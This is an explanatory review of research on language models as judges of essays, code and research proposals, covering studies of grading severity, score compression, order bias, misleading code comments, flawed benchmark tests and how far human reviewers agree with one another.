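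Gore and colleagues didn't test why the two groups differ. The other writers may be more lenient, or they may have had better students. Neither explanation easily accounts for the ratings of procedural skill, where both groups gave about 52% of students the top rating.

Writers did distinguish somewhat between the qualities they rated. In residency-based letters, individual ratings correlated at 0.34 to 0.56 with the writer's estimate of how little guidance the student would need as a resident. The correlations would probably have been higher if writers had copied one overall impression into every box.

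### Which causes apply to a language model?

A language model, like a referee, clearly can have a habitual style. Steady leniency does little harm when every comment comes from the same model, just as it does little harm when one referee writes every letter. Stock phrases do more harm because they take up space the model could have used to describe how each draft differs. If a company updates the model between drafts, the reader is in effect hearing from a different referee.

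Language model feedback probably avoids criticism as reference letters do, though for different reasons. UAH's *Legal Implications of Letters of Recommendation*, a university's guidance to its staff, warns that an unfavorable comment may well lead to a lawsuit. Referees may also have to face the student afterwards. Neither risk applies to a model, but developers train models partly on people's ratings of their replies, and people may rate praise more highly than criticism.

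A model has no history with the author, so it has no personal tie in the usual sense. But liking someone may affect an assessment even without a personal tie. In an experiment by Pajo, people rated the work of a teacher they knew only from a description, and those who liked the teacher gave more lenient ratings. A likeable narrator in a personal essay might similarly make a model's assessment more lenient.

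NeoAcademic points out that applicants don't ask people who dislike them for letters, and that many referees decline if they could write only a weak one. Some of the sameness among letters is therefore accurate, because the weakest cases drop out before anyone writes. This selection mostly doesn't apply to language models, which will comment on almost any draft, including bad ones. If a model praises all drafts equally, selection doesn't explain it. Users can reintroduce selection, though, by asking several models and keeping the most favorable reply.

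## How well do language models separate strong essays from weak ones?

A language model puts two randomly chosen essays in the same order as a human marker about two-thirds to three-quarters of the time. A second trained marker usually agrees with the first slightly more often. The most detailed evidence for this is Sunkavalli's audit, completed in August 2026, which treats language models the way exam boards treat human raters.

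### Twelve judges and 2,377 essays

The audit used 977 Portuguese essays and 1,400 English essays. Students wrote the Portuguese essays as practice for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, and submitted them to correction websites. Evaluators there scored each of five competencies from 0 to 200, for a total out of 1,000. The collection includes only one human score per essay, without identifying the evaluator. The English essays came from ASAP, a public collection of American school essays in which two trained raters scored each essay independently.

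Twelve models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen each scored every Portuguese essay three times. Eleven did the same for the English essays, because one provider withdrew a model partway through. Within each language, the models scored the same essays, so differences between models can't come from one having better essays to mark. The scoring took about 110,000 model calls and cost roughly $460.

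Sunkavalli fixed the main hypotheses and analyses before collecting any scores, which makes it harder to report only the results that look interesting. The tests of compression and of anchor essays, however, were exploratory. The judges could write only about 75 words per reply, so they gave scores without first writing out their reasoning. Judges that reason first may do better or worse.

### Similar rankings, very different marks

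The table shows six of the twelve judges on the Portuguese essays. QWK, unlike the correlation, penalizes severity as well as poor ranking.

| Judge | Average difference from human score | Correlation | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| Nova Lite | −148 | 0.47 | 0.18 |
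| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 | 0.25 |

The most lenient and the most severe judge differ by 219 points, yet they sort the essays about equally well. All twelve correlations with the human score fall between 0.47 and 0.56. If the scores follow bell curves, the judges put 66% to 69% of random pairs of essays in the same order as the human score.

Newer versions of a model differed from older ones much more in how harshly they scored essays than in how they ranked them. In five comparisons between an older and a newer model, average scores moved by 19 to 133 points, but the correlation never changed by more than 0.03. From Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, the correlation rose slightly while QWK fell from 0.36 to 0.25. The new version had mostly become harsher, so the drop in QWK alone doesn't show that it was worse at judging essays.

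Trained human raters differ much less in severity than the models do. On the English essays, the two raters' averages differed by at most 1% of the score range, while the 11 models' averages spanned 15% to 33% of it. Eleven judges will usually span a wider range than two, but the standard deviation of the models' averages was also 8 to 15 times the humans'. Severity also depends on the prompt. When Sunkavalli reworded the English rubric, the models' order from lenient to severe changed considerably (a Kendall's tau of 0.56), but rewording the Portuguese rubric barely changed it (0.89).

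The correlations for the Portuguese essays are probably too low, because a single, undocumented score is a noisy measure of quality. The English essays give a better idea of how well the models rank, because agreement between two raters provides a human ceiling. Across the four sets of essays, the best model's scores correlated with one rater's at 0.51 to 0.69, while the second rater's scores correlated with the first's at 0.62 to 0.77. At those correlations, the best model would put roughly 67% to 74% of random pairs of essays in the same order as the first rater, and the second rater would do so for 71% to 78%.

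On one set, which contained long narratives, the best model exceeded this ceiling, scoring 0.69 against 0.62. If the raters' errors are independent, a perfect judge would have scored about 0.79 on that set.

### Do the models really avoid high and low scores?

Studies of essay marking often report that models overrate weak essays and underrate strong ones. The raw Portuguese results fit this pattern. On average, the judges scored the weakest fifth of essays 62 points above the human score and the strongest fifth 216 points below it. Across all essays, they averaged 88 points below the human score, so relative to that average they were 150 points too generous to the weakest essays and 128 points too harsh on the strongest.

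But a perfect judge could produce the same pattern because of regression to the mean. Suppose essays average 6 out of 10 in true quality, and half of the variance in a marker's scores is random error. Some essays get an 8 partly by luck, so the essays marked 8 have an average true quality of only 7. Those marked 4 average 5. A judge who scored every essay at its true quality would therefore give these groups averages of 7 and 5, and would seem to be scoring too close to the middle.

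A second rater solves this problem if we group the essays by rater 1's score but compare the judge with rater 2. Rater 2 doesn't share rater 1's random errors, so rater 2's scores for the two groups average 7 and 5, the same as the perfect judge's. A judge that really compresses its scores still rates weak essays too high and strong ones too low. The method assumes that the two raters' errors are independent, so it can't remove a bias that both share.

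Sunkavalli ran this check on the four sets of English essays. A negative slope in the table means that the judges' scores fell further below rater 2's as the essays got better, as expected under compression. The last two columns compare typical errors (root mean squared error) in points.

| Essay set | Median slope | Compression? | Best model's error | Second rater's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
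| 1 | −0.72 on a 5-point range | Yes, all 11 judges | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| 2 | no clear slope | No | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| 7 | −3.28 on a 12-point range | Yes, all 11 judges | 3.54 | 1.88 |
| 8 | +2.04 on a 25-point range | Reversed | 2.63 | 2.74 |

The judges compressed the differences between weak and strong essays on two sets, did not compress them on a third, and exaggerated them on the long narratives. With only four sets, it is hard to tell why the results vary. The Portuguese essays have no second score, so some of the apparent compression there is an artifact, and there is no way to tell how much.

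Adding a constant to a model's scores doesn't help correct them if the model rates weak writers too high and strong ones too low.

### What repeated calls can and can't do

Asking a model the same question several times and averaging the answers is an obvious way to get a better score. To see how much it helps, we need to know where the variation in scores comes from. Sunkavalli split the variance of the Portuguese scores into components, of which these are the largest:

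| Source of variation | Variance | Standard deviation in points |
|---|---|---|
| Essays on the same topic | 13,716 | 117 |
| Severity of the judge | 4,048 | 64 |
| Judge-by-essay | 3,471 | 59 |
| Repeated calls | 1,877 | 43 |

The judge-by-essay component measures how far a particular judge likes or dislikes a particular essay, after allowing for the judge's severity and the essay's average score. If one judge scores every essay once, its severity doesn't affect the ranking, so the reliability of the ranking is

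13,716 / (13,716 + 3,471 + 1,877) = 0.72

This figure is calculated from the published components; Sunkavalli does not report it. Averaging three calls divides the last term by three and raises the reliability to 0.77. Even an infinite number of calls would only raise it to 0.80, because repeated calls don't average out the judge's own preferences. Averaging one score per essay from each of three different judges would raise it to 0.88. If each student picks a model at random, differences in severity between models also count as error, and the reliability of a single score falls to 0.59.

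All these figures measure agreement among judges, not accuracy. The essay component of 13,716 includes any preference the judges share, such as one for long sentences, and more calls would only measure that preference more precisely.

A user who repeats a question and gets the same score has learned little about whether the essay deserves it. In the audit's table of English essays, the typical errors are based on the average of three calls, and the best model still did worse than the second human rater on three of the four sets. Much of the variation between calls came from the temperature, a setting that controls the randomness of a model's replies. At a temperature of zero, one judge gave the same score every time, but average severity hardly changed for any of the judges.

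A study of law exams shows more clearly that models can agree on marks without being accurate, or at least without anyone being certain what the accurate marks are. Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, had three qualified examiners and 26 language models mark the same 15 answers from a mock Thai bar exam. Three leading models from early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro, agreed with one another much more than the examiners did (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.77 against 0.36).

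The examiners' disagreement came entirely from one question. The marking rules didn't cover answers that reached the correct conclusion but omitted a decisive section of the law. Two examiners gave such answers 6 to 8 out of 10, while the third gave them 1 or 2. Most of the models marked like the majority, and none consistently marked like the third examiner. On the other two questions, the examiners and the models agreed equally well. The models' higher agreement therefore doesn't show that they were better markers, since they mostly marked one way on a point that qualified examiners dispute.

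### What anchor essays repaired

A more promising remedy is to recalibrate the judge with anchor essays, which humans have already scored. The simplest correction takes the average amount by which the judge's scores fall below the human scores on the anchors and adds it to all the judge's later scores. Sunkavalli tried this with different numbers of anchors and measured the typical error on other Portuguese essays.

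| Correction | Typical error in points |
|---|---|
| None | 191 |
| Add a constant, 10 anchors | 167 |
| Add a constant, 30 anchors | 162 |
| Add a constant, 100 anchors | 160 |
| Add a constant and rescale, 100 anchors | 154 |
| Match the whole distribution of scores, 100 anchors | 178 |

Ten essays are enough to get most of the improvement. The most flexible correction does worse than the simple ones, probably because it overfits the 100 essays.

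The audit says that 133 points is 0.74 of a standard deviation, so the human scores have a standard deviation of about 180 points. A judge who gave every essay the average human score would therefore have a typical error of about 180 points. On average, the uncorrected judges did worse than that, and the corrected ones did only moderately better. Some of the remaining error comes from the human scores, but anchors can't improve how a judge ranks the essays.

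Pass marks show the same pattern. With a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all the essays and wrongly passed 1%, judged against the human scores. It misjudged 57% of the essays in total, so a teacher would have made fewer mistakes by passing everyone. After a correction based on 100 anchors, wrong fails dropped to 10% and wrong passes rose to 16%, so total errors fell by more than half, to 26% of the essays.

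Nova Lite was one of the most severe judges, so its uncorrected result is close to the worst case. But the problem was also common on the English essays. Measured against rater 2's scores on one set, the median uncorrected judge wrongly failed 66% of the essays, while rater 1 wrongly failed 4%.

### University assignments and newer models

The audit's newest judges date from early 2026. School essays are more likely than private coursework to be in a model's training data. Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026, *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*) evaluated GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash on 761 psychology assignments from three British universities. They used 153 assignments to choose the best of 27 prompts for each model and the other 608 to test the models.

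| University | Rank correlation with human marks |
|---|---|
| Cambridge | 0.58 to 0.67 |
| Nottingham | 0.43 to 0.46 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 0.34 to 0.43 |

The ranges cover the three models. GPT-5.4 was the best at Cambridge and the worst at Manchester Metropolitan, so one university couldn't have used the other's test results to choose a model. Most of the difference in average error between these two universities remained when the researchers compared assignments in the same grade band. Either the models performed worse on Manchester Metropolitan's assignments or the human marks there were less consistent. The study can't show which, because it had only one official mark per assignment.

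The models' marks looked heavily compressed. Assignments with human marks below 50 got 11.6 points too many on average, and those with a First (70 or above) got 11.9 too few. Regression to the mean must explain some of this, since the researchers grouped the assignments by the same noisy human marks they used as the criterion, but it probably doesn't explain all of it. A 10-point difference in the human marks went with a difference of only 2.5 to 3 points in the models' marks, a slope of 0.25 to 0.30. For a perfect judge, the slope would equal the reliability of the human marks. Corsi and colleagues cite correlations between British psychology markers of 0.47 to 0.93 on compulsory courses. Even at 0.47, a perfect judge's slope would be much steeper than the models'.

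A low slope can have two causes, because

slope = correlation × (spread of the model's marks / spread of the human marks)

A model with a correlation of 0.45 and 60% of the human spread has a slope of 0.27. Stretching its marks to the full human spread raises the slope to only 0.45, and the model still overrates weak work and underrates strong work because it often fails to separate the two. Stretching also magnifies its mistakes. Corsi and colleagues found that adding 3.9 points to all of Claude's marks cut its average error from 7.4 to 6.7 points, but stretching the marks as well raised the error to 7.6.

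Averaging the three models didn't reliably beat the best single model. All three differed from the human mark in the same direction on 63% of assignments, compared with the 19% expected if their errors were independent. Corsi and colleagues conclude that the models share their errors. This is likely, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because the human mark may itself be wrong. If a human marker was too harsh and all three models gave a more accurate mark, the models would be counted as erring in the same direction. Ruling this out would require several independent marks for each assignment.

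Some direct evidence suggests that the models responded to different things than the markers did. Measures of vocabulary, length and sentence structure, together with the university, explained 32% to 37% of the variance in each model's marks but 11% of the variance in the human marks. Random error in the human marks accounts for part of the gap, but complex sentences predicted higher marks from the models and had no detectable effect on the human marks.

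### Other studies of extreme scores

Several smaller studies report the same tendency to avoid extremes. *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments* (2026) tested two versions of ChatGPT on 50 bioscience essays, according to Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (2026). The models' marks were higher on average than the human marks and varied less. They were too high for weak essays and too low for strong ones. *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans* (Mathew, Taher and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that GPT and Llama models gave short or underdeveloped essays higher scores than people did.

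*MADRAG* (2026) looks at essays that at least one rater gave the lowest or highest possible score. A single model given only instructions missed these scores by more than 1.5 points on average. A system that retrieved similar essays with known scores and had several models debate the result missed by about 1 point. Choosing essays this way exaggerates the single model's error, because an extreme score is more likely than most to be partly luck, so even a perfect judge would have seemed too reluctant to give extreme scores. The improvement is more convincing because both systems scored the same essays. Debate without example essays helped much less, which suggests that the models needed to see what a top or bottom score looks like.

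If a model's scores vary less than human scores, that is evidence of compression. This evidence doesn't depend on grouping essays by a noisy score, although random error somewhat widens the spread of the human scores. In *MAGIC*, Jordan, Yin and colleagues (2025) found that a small open model's scores clustered near the middle while people used the whole scale, but they had only 48 essays. In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026) had their best model, Llama 3.1 70B, score almost 25,000 school essays from 1 to 6. The human scores had a standard deviation of 1.01. The model's scores had a standard deviation of 0.72 when the prompt gave only the scale and 0.91 when it included the full rubric, which describes each level. Adding the rubric therefore removed much of the compression in this case, and QWK rose from 0.53 to 0.60.

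The same study gives a reason to doubt that models simply reward length. Human scores for these essays had a correlation of 0.71 with word count, while the model's scores had a correlation of 0.47. But on a different collection of essays, written by people learning English, the model was more sensitive to length than the humans were.

### Scores for separate qualities

The models do worse at scoring separate qualities, which matters for revision. When Kucia and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B for separate scores on the learners' essays, its QWK was 0.57 for cohesion but only 0.20 for grammar, largely because it scored grammar a full point too low on a five-point scale. In another collection, the content scores agreed only moderately with the human ones (0.41) even though they were almost exactly right on average, so there was no overall severity to correct.

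Sub-scores can also suffer from halo, where one overall impression of an essay influences all of them. Sunkavalli first found slightly more halo in model judges than in trained human raters, but the difference disappeared when both scored the same qualities on the same essays. Asking for each quality in a separate call roughly halved the effect. This makes the sub-scores more independent of one another, which a useful diagnosis requires, but they could still be wrong.

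### Why do published results differ so much?

In *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected 65 studies from 2022 to August 2025. Reported agreement between models and human raters, measured by quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), ranged from 0.00 to 0.97. Many values were below 0.70, a common minimum for automated scoring. Most of the studies used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, which are now old. Some studies reported only their best result, while others reported an average. Agreement also tended to be higher on standard public collections than on ordinary classroom essays, so a teacher will probably see lower agreement than the results on those collections suggest.

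Some recent results are more favorable. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) found that models scored Estonian exam essays about as well as human raters, and that their scores often matched the raters' scores as closely as the raters' scores matched each other.

Models may also do better when they compare two essays than when they score each one separately. No More Marking, a company that runs essay assessments for schools, writes in *AI is uncannily good at judging writing* that models made baffling errors when they marked essays one at a time, but agreed closely with people when they chose the better of two. It reports 82% to 83% agreement with human choices in 2025–26. However, the company sells this service, and easy pairs would inflate the figure. A fair comparison with the figure of two-thirds to three-quarters for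 separate scores would need both methods to judge the same pairs.

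## How well do they separate sound code from faulty code?

Essay studies have to rely on human marks, which are noisy. Code studies can partly avoid this problem by running the programs. A researcher gives the judge a task and a program, and the judge decides whether the program is correct just by reading it. The researcher then runs the program on hidden tests, each pairing an input with the right output, and checks whether the judge's verdict agrees with the result.

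Suppose a function should return the largest number in a list, and it starts from a provisional maximum of 0. It works on any list that contains a positive number, but for −5, −3 and −8 it returns 0 instead of −3. A good judge detects this error. The tests reveal it only if they include a list of negative numbers, so passing them doesn't prove that a program is correct.

### Two answers from one model

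Tests make it easy to build pairs with one right and one wrong answer. In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o answer difficult questions several times each and kept only the questions with both right and wrong answers. From these they made 350 pairs, 42 of them on coding problems.

Both answers in a pair come from the same model, so a judge can't easily pick the right one by recognizing a stronger model's style. Using one model also helps because judges tend to favor their own answers. But the pairs are especially hard for the model that wrote them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose correctly in 64% of GPT-4o's pairs, but in only 45% of a second set built from its own answers.

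The judge compares each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and gets no credit if its two choices differ. A judge that guesses at random each time scores 25%, and one that always picks the first answer scores 0%. Early scores on the coding pairs were 26% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 60% for GPT-4o and 64% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These look less bad than the same scores would on an ordinary two-way choice, where guessing earns 50%.

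Those scores are out of date. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model from early 2025, got all 42 coding pairs right at its highest effort setting, though a judge that errs on 5% of such pairs would still get a perfect score about one time in nine. *JudgeProfile* (2026) lists JudgeBench scores of 93.5% for Kimi-K3 and 90.9% for the much smaller Qwen 3.6-27B, apparently before any attempt to steer their judgments. The percentages in that list all correspond to whole numbers of pairs out of 154, the size of JudgeBench's knowledge category, so they probably don't cover coding. The best knowledge score in the original paper was 68%.

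Tan and colleagues also compared how well four models judge and solve problems. All four solved the coding problems more often than they picked the right solution from a pair. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, solved 88% of the problems but judged only 64% of the pairs correctly. In mathematics, all four were better at judging. The scoring may explain part of the coding gap, since a judge needs two correct verdicts and a solver needs only one correct program. Still, a model that writes good code isn't necessarily good at reviewing it.

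### Harder pairs and the order of answers

*CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger set for code alone. It has 5,352 pairs based on programming contest problems, and the judge has to choose the correct program, the correct repair of a faulty program or the correct test case. The table shows how often four of the 26 judges chose the correct program, averaged over both orders of presentation. Guessing would score 50%.

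| Judge | Easy pairs | Medium | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 90% | 62% | 82% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 99% | 89% | 56% | 79% |
| Qwen3-8B | 94% | 78% | 48% | 71% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73% | 62% | 44% | 58% |

The first three write out long reasoning before answering, which seems to help a lot. Qwen3-8B is small, yet it did much better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All four models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably do better.

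Scores fall from the easy pairs to the hard ones partly because Jiang and colleagues sorted the pairs by how many of the best judges got them right. Judges are therefore bound to do badly on the hard pairs, which also explains how some scores can be below 50%.

The model that wrote the code is a more independent guide to difficulty. Average accuracy across 12 judges was 79% on pairs written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 69% on those by Gemini 2.5 Flash and 62% on those by Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was also the strongest judge of the three on the full set. A stronger model's mistakes may be subtler. Its pairs also come from harder problems, because it solves the easy ones every time and the researchers dropped any problem without a wrong answer.

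Swapping the order of the two programs changed accuracy by up to 14 percentage points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet consistently did better when the correct program came second, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least affected. Averaging over both orders obscures this bias. A judge that is right 80% of the time in one order and 66% in the other averages 73%, but a user who asks only once doesn't know which figure applies. Asking in both orders and treating a contradiction as a tie guards against this and takes only one extra query. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) notes that earlier studies also found code judges sensitive to the choice of model, the task format and the prompt.

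Judges did worse when they scored each program separately from 1 to 5, mostly because about half the pairs tied. QwQ-32B gave the correct program a higher score in 46% of pairs, a lower one in 7% and the same score in 47%. Counting each tie as half, as the AUC does, raises its accuracy to 69%, much closer to the 77% it reached when choosing between the programs directly. The ties are not surprising, because a judge that thinks both programs are correct has no good reason to score them differently.

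### Hits and false alarms

In most code review, the reviewer judges one proposed change rather than comparing two, and either flags it as faulty or lets it through. Flagging a faulty change is a hit, and flagging a sound one is a false alarm. Suppose three reviewers review the same 100 changes, 20 of which are faulty.

| Reviewer | Hits | False alarms | J | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
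| Flags everything | 20 of 20 | 80 of 80 | 0 | 20% |
| Flags almost everything | 19 of 20 | 72 of 80 | 0.05 | 21% |
| Flags selectively | 14 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 0.60 | 64% |

Youden's J is the hit rate minus the false alarm rate. The second reviewer catches 95% of faults, but it also flags 90% of sound changes, so a flag raises the chance that a change is faulty only from 20% to 21%. The selective reviewer misses five more faults but raises 64 fewer false alarms.

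If a missed fault could expose customers' passwords, a team might reasonably accept many false alarms to catch a few more faults. But a reviewer that flags every change doesn't help, because the developers still have to check every change themselves. A model can also flag too much within a single change. If it leaves ten comments and only one points to a real fault, it will still get a perfect score in a study that counts only the faults caught.

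For some older models, rejection rates are available for both correct and incorrect programs. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) collected 200 correct and 200 incorrect human-written programs in each of five languages and removed the comments. In Python, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected 81% of the incorrect programs and 36% of the correct ones, while GPT-4o rejected 63% and 15%. J, the difference between the two rates, was 0.45 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.48 for GPT-4o, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught more of the incorrect programs but was no better at telling them from correct ones.

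Model judges sometimes reject sound code for reasons unrelated to whether it works. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) found that every judge it tested underestimated the correctness of human-written code. In 19% of the wrong rejections, the judge misunderstood what a statement did. In others, it objected to code it couldn't see, such as part of Java's standard library, or to something other than correctness.

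### Misleading comments and variable names

Moon and colleagues then edited the programs without changing what they did. The table gives GPT-4o's results for Python.

| Edit | Incorrect programs rejected | Correct programs rejected | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.1% | 15.3% | 0.48 |
| Added the comment "correct code" | 51.0% | 7.8% | 0.43 |
| Replaced variable names with random letters | 55.4% | 12.7% | 0.43 |
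| Added comments describing the wrong task | 82.5% | 39.5% | 0.43 |

The misleading comments lowered accuracy on correct programs the most. Moon and colleagues rightly present such drops as evidence that the judges aren't robust, but the edits mainly changed how severe the judge was. Comments describing the wrong task made GPT-4o reject many more programs, both correct and faulty, while the words "correct code" made it accept more of both. J fell only slightly. It also fell in C++, Java and JavaScript, by 0.02 to 0.12 for these three edits. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet in Python, J rose slightly with the "correct code" comment, from 0.45 to 0.48.

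These figures assume that every program gets the same edit. In practice, some programmers praise their own code and others leave outdated comments. If the incorrect programs are labeled "correct code" and comments in the correct ones describe the wrong task, GPT-4o accepts 49% of the incorrect programs and 60.5% of the correct ones, and J drops to 0.12. Telling the judges to write test cases first didn't remove the bias.

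Ignoring comments altogether isn't an obvious remedy, because honest comments are useful. When Jiang and colleagues stripped comments from the programs in their pairs, average accuracy fell by about one point. (A comment that describes the wrong task is also a fault in its own right, and a reviewer should point it out. It just doesn't make the program incorrect.)

### When the tests are wrong

Tests are a worse criterion for real software work than for contest problems, because real tasks are less exact about what a program should do. SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark of 500 reported problems from open-source Python projects, grades a patch (a set of changes to the code) by running the project's own tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines 138 of these problems that OpenAI's o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts.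 At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of them.

Some tests were too narrow. One required a function called `get_annotation`, which was not named in the problem description, so a patch that fixed the problem with a differently named function failed. Other tests checked for work that the description didn't ask for. In one case, the original developers had fixed three problems at once and the tests covered all three, but the model was given a description of only one.

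OpenAI chose problems that its model struggled with, so the flaws are probably less common elsewhere. But the flawed 59.4% of those 138 problems amounts to 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. OpenAI then recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks are broken. Some have the opposite fault, with tests that check too little, so an incomplete fix passes. Human reviewers found this fault in 9.4% of the tasks, and an automated review in 4.1%.

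Faulty tests can make a judge look worse than it is. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) had language models judge patches for 250 SWE-bench Verified problems, written by 35 versions of a coding agent, a system in which a model edits files and runs commands by itself. The judges accepted failed patches more often when they came from better versions. A follow-up with eight versions of a different agent on the same problems found the same pattern, with an average rank correlation of 0.94 between an agent's capability and the rate of false acceptance.

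Even a perfect judge could appear to accept a larger share of a stronger agent's faulty patches, so this pattern doesn't necessarily mean that better agents make more convincing mistakes. Suppose the tests wrongly reject 10% of correct patches and never accept a faulty one. If a weak agent writes 50 correct patches and 50 faulty ones, the tests reject 55, including five correct ones. The perfect judge accepts those five, so its apparent false acceptance rate is 9%. If a strong agent writes 80 correct patches and 20 faulty ones, the tests reject 28, including eight correct ones, and the same judge's rate is 29%.

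Li compared agents on the same problems, so the result can't be explained by the agents failing on different ones. But even on the same problem, the stronger agent's rejected patch is more likely to be correct, which could still explain the result. Having people review the rejected patches would help decide between the explanations, but Li hasn't done this yet.

If the judges really do accept more faulty patches from better agents, recalibration can backfire. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct patches from both the old and the new version of an agent, but 40% of the old version's faulty patches and 50% of the new one's. Both versions are right 60% of the time. The judge accepts 70% of the old version's patches and 74% of the new one's, which looks like a four-point improvement. The standard correction, using the error rates measured on the old version, is

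estimated success rate = (acceptance rate − false acceptance rate) / J

With the old J of 0.5, the estimate for the new version is (0.74 − 0.40) / 0.5, or 68%. The correction has doubled the false improvement from four points to eight. In Li's data, this kind of correction raised the error in comparing versions from 3.8 to 19.5 points.

### What would a maintainer accept?

A patch can pass every test and still be unwelcome to a project's maintainers, the people who decide what goes into it. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, asked four open-source maintainers to review 296 AI-written patches to three projects. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers also reviewed old patches by people, all of which the projects had accepted at the time, and didn't know whether a model or a person had written each patch.

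The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, which gives some idea of how noisy their decisions were, although they had to work without their usual automated checks. After adjusting for this noise, METR estimates that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Some of the rejected patches had poor style or broke other code, and some didn't fix the problem at all. The models had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor can usually revise, so the result is better evidence about the tests than about what the models could eventually achieve.

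The choice of criterion can therefore change which reviewer looks best. If a model rejects half of the patches that pass the tests, scoring it against the tests counts all of those rejections as false alarms, but those rejections might all be correct when scored against the maintainers' decisions.

FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding-agent company Cognition, tries to grade code by the maintainers' standard. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) explain that maintainers write the criteria for tasks in their own projects and spend more than 40 hours on each task. Some criteria are blocking, which means a maintainer would refuse a change that failed them. A solution that fails any blocking criterion scores zero. Otherwise, its score is a weighted total of the criteria it meets.

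One task asks for a new function to print all of a program's warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly to the error output. The result on the screen is the same, so a test of the output wouldn't detect the difference. But if someone later changes where the function sends warnings, only the first line will go to the new place. The maintainer made printing the whole warning through the function a blocking criterion.

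Each task's author also has to test whether the grading can separate levels of quality, and does more than most users of a rubric do. The author writes four solutions meant to score at different points from 0 to 100%, tries to get a passing score with a deliberately bad solution, and checks that a valid but unusual one doesn't fail.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks, 43% more blocking criteria and more emphasis on thoroughness. For example, if the same bug occurs in two places and the request mentions only one, a thorough solution fixes both. The scores of eight models ranged from 44% to 55% on version 1.1 and from 18% to 45% on version 2.0. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest on both. The two versions put 24 of the 28 pairs of models in the same order, which suggests that most of the extra spread reflects real differences rather than noise.

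FrontierCode measures how well models write code, not how well they review it. Its graded solutions could also be used to test reviewers, by checking whether a model flags those that fail a blocking criterion. However, language models already grade the solutions on code quality criteria, such as readability and design, so on those criteria the test would partly measure whether one model agrees with another.

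## How well do they separate good proposals and papers from poor ones?

Hidden tests can show whether most programs work, but grant proposals and research papers have no comparable check. Researchers mostly compare the model's judgments with those of expert reviewers, who often disagree with one another, so even another expert would score low on this comparison.

### How far do expert reviewers agree?

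Studies of grant reviewing often report an intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between applications rather than disagreement between reviewers. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* cites values of 0.18 to 0.37 for nine programs at the US National Science Foundation and 0.38 to 0.55 for six research areas at the Austrian Science Fund. Because noise in the ratings lowers any correlation with them, even scores from a judge who knew the true quality of each American application would correlate with such ratings at only about 0.42 to 0.61.

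*Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, however, found high agreement on proposals to an EU funding program, and suggested that the high quality of the proposals may be part of the reason. If so, the agreement is weaker evidence that reviewers can tell good proposals from poor ones, because reviewers who give nearly every proposal a high score will agree without separating them.

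Reviewers also agree more about weak applications than about strong ones. When pairs of reviewers judged whether applications deserved funding in *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, they agreed on 81% to 82% of the poorer applications but only 33% to 35% of the top-scoring ones. Some of this difference comes from where the funding cutoff falls. If 1 is the best score and funding requires a score below 2, reviewers who give a 3 and a 4 both reject the application, while reviewers who give a 1 and a 2 disagree. Still, a funder can rely on reviewers more for screening out weak applications than for choosing among good ones.

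It is hard to say what would make reviewers agree more. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) examined 134,991 reviews for four Norwegian funders. They tested factors such as reviewers' experience, expertise and similarity to one another, and most had small effects.

For papers, the best evidence comes from NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference that has twice sent some submissions to two separate groups of reviewers. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) describes the first experiment, which covered 170 of 1,678 submissions in 2014. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) describes the second, which covered 10% of submissions in 2021. The two groups agreed on 75.8% of decisions in 2021, according to *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025).

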